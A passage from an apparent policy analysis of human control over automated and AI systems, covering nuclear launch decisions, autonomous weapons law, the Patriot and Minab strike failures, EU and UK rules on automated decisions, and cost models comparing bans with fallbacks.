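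A British minister also couldn't shut down servers in another country. If the purchasing agent used a model running in Virginia, closing every data centre in Britain might stop the agent's program but would leave the model available to everyone else. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that members of the House of Lords wanted such emergency powers, and that critics thought Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. A kill switch doesn't reduce that reliance, and using it could leave British companies without a service they need.

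The House of Commons hadn't considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the government's amendment is meant to establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such inspections could give a minister better evidence for a shutdown, but the power to inspect a company doesn't allow a minister to close a data centre.

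## Human control of nuclear weapons and lethal force

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a minister can reopen a data centre closed by mistake. Most people who would let software drive cars or clear mammograms oppose fully automating nuclear weapons, and a ban on full automation has wider support here than in any other area. People agree much less about conventional weapons, some of which already select and hit targets without human approval.

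### Why nuclear launch is the easiest case

One mistaken launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the country it hit would probably retaliate before anyone could explain the mistake. Engineers also have no real example on which to train or test a system meant to recognise a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever suffered one. Waymo, by contrast, can assess the safety of its driverless cars by counting crashes over 271 million miles.

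Nuclear early-warning systems have produced many false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings.

False alarms are especially dangerous between countries that fear a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic problem in 1960:

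1. Each country fears that the other will strike first and destroy its missiles on the ground.
2. Each is therefore tempted to launch as soon as it believes an attack is coming.
3. Each knows that the other is tempted, which makes a first strike look more likely.

Automating the launch would make this worse. The other side would have to fear software faults as well as hostile intentions, and leaders would have no time to telephone each other.

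The best argument for automation is that it lets leaders ignore a doubtful warning, because they trust that retaliation will follow even if they wait and die. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which was meant to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a deep bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needed an automated system of its own. But crewed missile submarines offer much the same reassurance, since an attacker can't expect to find them all.

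### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

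Invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a quiet night is one in 100,000, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If every false alarm shows a handful of missiles, but only one in 100 real attacks would, an alarm showing a handful has about a 0.01% chance of being real.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might have been one in 100. The same alarm would then have been 91% likely to be real, or about 9% likely after Petrov allowed for the small number of missiles. A careful officer might well have reported an attack. Petrov judged correctly partly because he already believed an attack was unlikely, and he could easily have believed otherwise. Three weeks earlier, humans had made every decision when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that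 had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

The episode shows that a system wired to launch on the satellites' signal would have done so. It also shows how a person can use knowledge that a machine lacks, in this case an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, though an engineer could also have programmed the computer to reject a warning of five missiles without radar support. It doesn't show that Petrov alone prevented a war, because he commanded no missiles and the leaders above him might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. His decision was also not typical, if his own account is right. He later said that he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed it on.

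### What governments have promised

| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political, with no inspections |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in American law, with no penalty |
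| UN General Assembly resolution on nuclear command systems, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command and communication systems that use AI | Not binding; more than 100 states in favour, the United States and Russia against |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Asks states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement | Not binding; more than 150 states in favour, the United States and Russia against |

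The first two commitments concern the decision to launch and the steps that carry it out. Neither deals directly with an AI system that interprets satellite data, estimates how likely an attack is and ranks the president's options. A president who had ten minutes to decide and saw only that system's output would still be making the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States also committed to human control of the actions critical to informing the decision. The UN resolution on nuclear command systems is similarly broad. The United States voted against it despite having already rejected machine-launched missiles in its own law, so a vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants them.

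### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

For conventional weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. (Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, uses the same definition.) The directive requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

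The directive's requirement is weaker than a human in the loop. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person might assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

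Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it detects. With a human in the loop, an operator would have to approve each attack. Under the directive, the commander might only need to establish beforehand that only the enemy has such radars, that no civilians are nearby, and that the drone will stop after two hours. If a bus full of refugees parks beside a radar after 90 minutes, the commander's judgement is out of date and no operator is there to reassess it.

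The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The directive itself is only a departmental policy, and President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite it.

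### Senator Slotkin's bill and the 2027 defence act

Several senators want to put limits into law, where the Pentagon can't change them. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4113, which the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin introduced on 17 March, would ban three military uses of AI:

- Launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.
- Monitoring or targeting people in the United States without an individual legal basis.
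- Killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The defence secretary could waive the last ban for a particular weapon, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that the circumstances were extraordinary and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to do something its commander didn't intend.

The bill could therefore allow an exception for conventional weapons if an AI system performed well enough, but no test result would permit the system to launch a nuclear weapon. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of the bill from Senator Slotkin's office, defends this on the grounds that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

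It would be hard to prove that an autonomous weapon is at least as reliable as human operators. If operators made a given kind of mistake once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without that mistake to be 95% confident that the weapon made it no more often. They would also have to imitate an enemy who kept changing tactics. Testers also could not tell from an average error rate whether every copy of the weapon would make its mistakes on the same day.

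Slotkin's proposal became part of a larger effort. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. This version would ban AI from any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation, and would require that operators of autonomous weapons be able to supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to record why they selected each target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets as well. The office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

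News reports made the rules sound stricter than they were. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* described a possible ban on autonomous systems killing "without human authorization". The committee's text kept the directive's phrase about appropriate judgement, which needn't mean that a human authorises each attack. Liang finds that the text largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it misleading to say that the legislation proposed that summer would "prohibit" military AI. According to Newswav, the Pentagon said it already complied with what Slotkin was asking for, so the wording might have little practical effect until a later administration wanted to relax the requirements.

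The House of Representatives passed its bill on 22 July. The House committee's draft required the Pentagon to update its directive and left more of the detail to the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the level of autonomy at which crewless ships must operate. Liang had warned that the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons faced an uncertain path through Congress, so the June wording does not show what will become law.

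### Missile salvos, jammed links and rivals

Requiring human approval for every shot could get a ship's crew killed. Suppose an anti-ship missile flying at 800 metres per second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away, 30 seconds from impact. The ship's system needs 8 seconds to track it and must fire at least 12 seconds before impact, which leaves 10 seconds for a decision. An operator who needs 4 seconds for each approval can deal with two missiles in that time, but eight arriving together would take 32 seconds.

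Navies solve this by having a person switch on an automatic mode when an attack seems likely and switch it off afterwards. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defences of this kind from its senior review, provided operators supervise them and they don't select people as targets. The need for speed is a convincing reason to automate such defences, but not nuclear launch. A long-range missile takes around half an hour to arrive, and a country whose submarines can survive the attack doesn't need to reply within minutes.

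Drones raise a different problem, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. If an attack drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link one kilometre from a tank, it must fly the last 50 seconds without supervision. If it had to turn back, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Letting it continue towards the tank that the operator chose preserves most of the human control, although a civilian car might pull up in those 50 seconds and the operator could not call off the attack. Letting it look for another target if the tank has gone would give up much more control, because the drone would choose what to attack. A law could allow drones to continue towards a chosen target and forbid them to select a new one, but a commander losing a battle would have a strong incentive to ignore the distinction.

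An army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, so a government may refuse to accept limits unless it can check that its rivals obey them. This objection to limits is strong for drones and missile defence, where being faster wins fights. It is much weaker for nuclear launch. If Russia let a computer launch its missiles, the United States would be in greater danger, but copying Russia would add a second source of accidents without removing the first.

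### What inspectors could check

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a weapon's software requires human approval before an attack. A drone could require approval during an inspection, then attack without it after a software update the next morning. Countries would also be reluctant to show a rival the code that controls their weapons.

Records are a more promising thing to check. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's role, and use cryptography to prove later that nobody had altered it. The method could work like this:

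1. The control station saves the target data, the operator's decision and the times of both.
2. A program calculates a short code from the file, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The army gives the hash to an international body and keeps the file secret.
4. If someone alleges an unlawful attack, the army hands the file to investigators, who recalculate the hash and compare the two.

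An army's records might show that an operator approved 60 targets in a minute, which would be good evidence that the approvals were a formality. But the army could record a false approval or leave out an attack, and investigators would need evidence from the battlefield to discover the omission.

Nuclear weapons offer more to inspect. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, crews need hours or days to attach the warheads, and no computer can do it alone. Inspectors could check the storage sites. But the larger nuclear powers keep many missiles ready to fire and would see separation as a serious military sacrifice.

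### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, a missile defence system that tracks and classifies objects automatically. On 23 March 2003 a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at its radar, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. British investigators found several causes, including classification rules that were too broad, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal, and the Patriot crew's training.

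On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had again misidentified an aircraft as a missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but not to fire. The operators had misunderstood which mode the battery was in. It was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The Tornado's crew, by contrast, had died with a human in the loop.

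The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more oversight of the system. Patriot had been designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified just one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

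A reviewer can help in this situation by knowing what else is in the sky. The Patriot crews often didn't know this, because their links to other units were poor. They had little to go on besides the computer's answer, like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the experiment described earlier.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, an American military system built by the software company Palantir, uses AI to combine intelligence and help staff find and select targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

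That pace alone doesn't prove that human approval was nominal. One reviewer would have had 86 seconds per target, but 40 teams working in parallel would each have had almost an hour per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets months earlier. What they knew about each target matters more than the pace.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the deaths at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Accounts of the cause come from different places and don't all agree:

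- Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report doesn't support its own headline, which blames AI alone.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
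- David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He gave this as a belief, not as something he knew from the inquiry.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It delayed its review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for the results in July, but the Pentagon hadn't released them by 26 November. A United Nations mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds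 to believe that the strike was a war crime. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much Maven contributed until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

If Petraeus is right that old data was to blame, human approval of the strike did not prevent the children's deaths. A reviewer who sees only a target's coordinates, its label as a military site and an old photograph has no reason to object, even with more time to look. A new photograph or a public map might have shown a playground. Software could make such checks on every target the night before a strike, so one remedy for bad AI-assisted decisions may be more automation, used to check the target data.

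The Pentagon could also test its reviewers by planting errors in an exercise, such as a target listed as a barracks that is now a clinic. If the reviewers approved most of these targets, the Pentagon would know before the next war that it needed more recent intelligence or a slower pace of strikes.

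## Laws against fully automated decisions and what they cost

Civilian laws on automated decisions mostly cover decisions that someone can still correct, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. Lawmakers can therefore choose when a person has to get involved, and that choice largely determines what a rule costs. They can require a person to decide beforehand, let people ask for a human review afterwards, or require only that someone be able to step in.

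| Rule | What it covers | When a person is involved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, or on request under some exceptions | Applies since 2018 |
| British data law of 2025 | The same kinds of decision | On request, or before the decision for most uses of sensitive data | Applies since February 2026 |
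| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "High-risk" AI systems | Able to intervene, with prior checks for some biometric matches | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's health insurance law | Refusals of treatment on medical grounds | Before the refusal | Applies since January 2025 |
| California's truck bills | Self-driving heavy vehicles | In the cab throughout | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |

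### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that companies must obey even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent may automate the decision, but must afterwards let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest it.

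The court's best-known ruling on Article 22, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details as a trade secret, and it said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The court disagreed, for these reasons:

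1. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
2. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".
3. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly and was itself a decision under Article 22.
4. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA wouldn't count as the decision-maker and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

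The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. It also closes the loophole in which one company's software effectively decides and another company's employee signs the letter. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The court didn't say how often a bank must follow the score before the score counts as the decision. A bank that refused 98 of every 100 low scorers would presumably fall under the ruling, while one that refused 60 would have a good argument that its staff make the decisions.

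The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

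### Britain switches to review on request

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A company may now usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and has a human intervene if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

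Lenders can spend much less on human review if employees check only the refusals that applicants challenge, instead of every application. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000. If an employee spends ten minutes on each application, reviewing them all takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. If applicants challenge 1% of refusals, reviewing only those takes 50 hours.

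The saving is so large partly because few people appeal. In 2023, Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, according to the health research organisation KFF. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to at most 44 reversals. The high reversal rate suggests that plenty of the other denials were also wrong, though many were no doubt correct. A right of appeal mostly helps people who know about it and have the time to use it.

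British employers often failed to involve a person even under the stricter rule. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the British data protection regulator, the ICO, found that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most thought their software only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The regulator published its findings about two months after the law changed, so they probably describe mainly practice under Article 22. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the findings come from just over 30 employers who volunteered. Employers with something to hide seem less likely to volunteer, so the problem may be worse among those who didn't.

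### The EU's AI Act requires a means to intervene

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act requires something closer to a human on the loop, though it is often described as requiring a human in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't require them to approve each action.

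The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if the EU or a member state considers the second check disproportionate, it can drop that check for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A water plant would then have to switch to another way of dosing, which the article doesn't require it to have. Perez adds that the Act doesn't specify who may press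 the stop button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can measure their effects. The rules will cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and essential utilities from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation that postponed the rules is dated 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October they had published one, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay postponed the problem without fixing it.

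### A clinician for every refusal in California

California's SB 1120 stops health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or other clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision. California had long reserved such refusals for clinicians, and the new law makes clear that this rule still applies when insurers use AI.

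The rule applies only to refusals because a wrong refusal may harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Insurers may still let software approve treatment. If an insurer receives 100,000 requests and would refuse 10,000, its clinicians have to read only those 10,000. This makes the rule much cheaper than requiring a clinician for every decision, and patients with straightforward requests don't have to wait for a clinician to sign off.

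Little public evidence yet shows whether the law has reduced wrongful refusals, but an earlier case shows how it could fail. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process didn't deny anyone care because it dealt with claims after treatment. If ProPublica's figures are right, a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have made no difference, because doctors were already signing off the refusals.

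### A driver in every truck

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Teamsters union backed it to protect safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing regulation was enough, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

Requiring a human driver in an automated truck can add travel time as well as wages. American truckers may drive for 11 hours and must then rest for 10. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes just under 17 hours without stops and almost 27 with the rest. If the rest rules also apply to a safety operator, the requirement removes most of the time that automation would save.

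Supporters of the bills can point out that a heavy truck does far more damage than a car in a crash, and that Waymo's crash record doesn't cover trucks. The evidence that driverless trucks are safe is also weaker than the evidence for driverless cars. Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although Aurora said the truck didn't need one.

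### How bans fail

Existing laws encourage token approval more than any other failure. An employer that must involve a person can comply most cheaply by paying someone to click "approve", and the experiments on reviewers described earlier suggest that even a conscientious person will miss many errors. Courts and regulators can examine whether the person had a real role. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to remove drivers from its app. The British regulator's test, as DLA Piper summarises it, is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Outsiders can rarely tell careful review from token approval without data, so the law could require companies to publish how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted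 errors they catch.

Work can also move to a place with weaker rules. For years California excluded heavy vehicles from its permits for driverless cars, and companies developed driverless trucks largely in Texas and other states that allowed them. A ban on automated factories could send production abroad. A law that applies based on where the customer is would be harder to avoid. A lender that moves its servers from Frankfurt to Singapore still has to obey the GDPR when it lends to people in Germany, and the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

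A company that voluntarily keeps people in charge faces the competitive penalty that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The penalty would be large in American trucking, because drivers account for roughly two-fifths of a company's running costs.

A sector-wide rule removes this penalty. In trucking, the limit on driving hours binds every company, so none loses business by letting its drivers sleep. Customers pay for this rest through higher freight prices, whichever company they choose. Such rules also need enforcement. Drivers easily falsified their paper logs, so from December 2017 regulators required most trucks to have electronic ones. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found that violations of the hours limits fell but crashes didn't, and that some drivers apparently sped to make up the time. A rule requiring human approval could similarly increase recorded approvals without reducing errors.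 It also can't bind foreign competitors unless they sell in the country that made it.

The last difficulty is deciding which systems are "critical". The AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in operating water, energy, road traffic and digital infrastructure. At the river plant, that clearly includes the software that sets the chlorine dose. But the AI agent that orders the chlorine could also leave the town without safe water, and a lawyer could reasonably call it office software. The plant will need permission to automate even its payroll if the law covers everything that might matter in some chain of events, but a law that covers only the dosing pump will lead to dangerous decisions being made by programs outside the definition.

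The SCHUFA judgment suggests deciding whether a system is critical by looking at what happens in practice when it gives a bad answer. The purchasing agent isn't critical if the plant has two months of chlorine in store and someone checks the stock each week, but it is if the plant keeps two days' supply and nobody checks. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly assign levels of oversight to tasks instead of whole industries. In their scheme, software may balance a grid's load within milliseconds without anyone's approval, but a person must approve the steps that restore service after a failure.

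### When a ban is worth $40 million a year

Even a ban that works as intended has to be compared with other ways of reducing the same risk. In a hypothetical company or small sector, automation saves $40 million a year but has a yearly probability p of causing a failure that costs $5 billion. A ban would remove 80% of that risk but forfeit the whole saving, while a fallback would remove 60% and cost $5 million a year.

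In millions of dollars, the expected yearly cost of each policy is:

- No safeguard: 5,000p
- Fallback: 5 + 0.4 × 5,000p = 5 + 2,000p
- Ban: 40 + 0.2 × 5,000p = 40 + 1,000p

The ban is cheaper than the fallback when

40 + 1,000p < 5 + 2,000p
35 < 1,000p
p > 0.035

So the extra fifth of the risk that the ban removes is worth the extra $35 million only if the failure would otherwise occur more often than about once in 29 years.

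| Yearly chance of failure (p) | No safeguard | Fallback | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5m | $7m | $41m |
| 1% | $50m | $25m | $50m |
| 3.5% | $175m | $75m | $75m |
| 5% | $250m | $105m | $90m |

The fallback is worth having once p, the yearly probability of failure, exceeds about 0.17%, or one failure in 600 years. It is the best of the three options when p is between that level and 3.5%.

A government could also require both. If the fallback removed 60% of the risk left by the ban, the two together would cost 45 + 400p. That is cheaper than the fallback alone when p exceeds 2.5%, and cheaper than the ban alone when p exceeds about 0.8%. On these assumptions, a ban without a fallback is never the best policy, because at any risk high enough to justify the ban, adding the fallback for another $5 million saves more than it costs.

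### What would change the answer

The 3.5% threshold depends on the invented figures, and some changes move it a long way:

| Change | The ban beats the fallback when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| The failure does the equivalent of $25 billion of harm | 0.7% |
| The fallback has decayed and removes only 20% of the risk | 1.2% |
| The company spends $10 million a year to keep the fallback at 60% | 3.0% |
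| Approval is so nominal that the ban removes only 60% of the risk | Never |

The $5 billion figure can be too low when a failure causes irreversible losses. An insurer can pay to rebuild a pumping station but can't replace the people who died while it was broken, and counting those deaths might raise the figure to $25 billion. Some losses are so bad that people would rather limit their probability than put a price on them. If a town will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance of the failure, the fallback alone is enough if p is at most 0.25%, the ban alone if p is at most 0.5%, and both together if p is at most 1.25%. The $40 million a year that the ban gives up may also include the value of lives saved. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so if the $40 million came entirely from fewer fatal accidents, the ban would result in about three more deaths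 a year.

Usually nobody knows p. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that it is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is 4.4%, so the ban is the better choice, even though the experts think the technology is probably quite safe. Two years of full operation without a failure would lower the average to 3.2%, making the fallback the better choice. But a ban prevents anyone from gathering this evidence, unless another country takes the risk. A ban adopted because of uncertainty therefore needs to include a way to learn about p, or it will last indefinitely whatever the true risk is. Learning can also be slow, since the company would need about 84 years without a failure to be 95% confident that p is below 3.5%.

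If staff lose their skills and the fallback removes 20% of the risk instead of 60%, a ban becomes the better policy at a third of the original threshold. Spending another $5 million a year on drills to prevent this would pay for itself if p exceeds 0.25%. A ban can also become less effective if reviewers start approving everything. It may then remove no more risk than the fallback does, at eight times the cost.

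### Delays, limits and staged permission

Several rules cost less than a ban because they restrict only the most dangerous part of automation. A delay gives someone time to object before an action takes effect, as with the bank transfer described earlier. A benefits office could do the same by continuing payments for two weeks after an automated decision to stop them. If it stops 1,000 claims a year worth £100 a week each, the delay costs at most £200,000. If 50 of those decisions are wrong, the households affected have two weeks to complain before they lose any income. The delay does not help a household that never opens the letter about the decision, so the office should also have someone check the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

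A limit on what software may do reduces the size of a failure rather than its likelihood. In the example above, a limit that kept the worst loss to $1 billion would remove 80% of the expected cost, as much as the ban would, and might preserve most of the saving. Like the bank's delay, the limit would have to apply to the total of the software's actions as well as to each one.

California's insurance law suggests restricting automated refusals but not automated approvals. In the benefits office from the earlier example, which decides 20,000 claims a year, software could grant claims but leave every refusal to a caseworker. If a fifth of the claims end in refusal, the office would need four caseworkers instead of 20. It would keep most of the saving from automation, and nobody would lose an income because of a machine's decision alone. Wrongly granted claims would cost public money, so the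 office would need to cap the number of automated approvals per day and check a sample of them.

Staged permission is the best approach when p is unknown, because it produces evidence while keeping failures small. A regulator might allow automation at one of 64 similar plants, then two, then four, with each permission expiring unless the regulator renews it. A failure at the first plant would cost about $78 million if the harm is proportional to the number of plants. If the number of automated plants doubled every six months, all 64 would be automated after three years. That is long enough to reveal a serious fault that occurs every year or two, but probably not one that occurs every 20 years, so the last stages still need a fallback.

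The law could require that fallback and regulators could test it. For instance, a plant's permission to run automatically might lapse if its crew failed two drills in a row. The operator would then have a strong reason to keep the crew in practice, and a competitor couldn't gain an advantage by laying off its own crew. But a crew that has just failed a drill is poorly prepared to run the plant without the software, so the regulator would have to allow a few weeks for retraining and make sure that someone else could help in the meantime.

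### A bank's protocol for when not to automate

Companies also need a way to make these choices job by job. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one for financial services. They work at the AI research lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though the protocol isn't the bank's official policy. It asks five questions about a job, in this order, and stops at the first failure:

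1. Would automation save at least 15%? If not, keep the person.
2. Would the company lose knowledge that people can't easily write down? If the risk is too high, keep the person.
3. Would the company become less able to cope with failures? If so, keep the person.
4. Might regulators require human oversight, now or later? If so, let AI do the work under a person's supervision.
5. Would customers or staff lose trust? If so, let AI assist while a person decides.

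Each of the four risks gets a score from 0 to 1 and fails at 0.70. A job that passes everything then faces a combined score, in which knowledge and regulation each count for 30%, resilience for 25% and trust for 15%. If the total reaches 0.60, a person must supervise. The paper applies the protocol to four stylised jobs, all of which would save 50%:

| Job | Deciding score | Result |
|---|---|---|
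| Entering invoices | Combined score 0.10 | Automate |
| Sorting technical incidents | Resilience 0.82 | Keep the person |
| Coaching managers | Trust 0.83 | AI assists, person decides |
| Reviewing system designs | Knowledge 0.80 | Keep the person |

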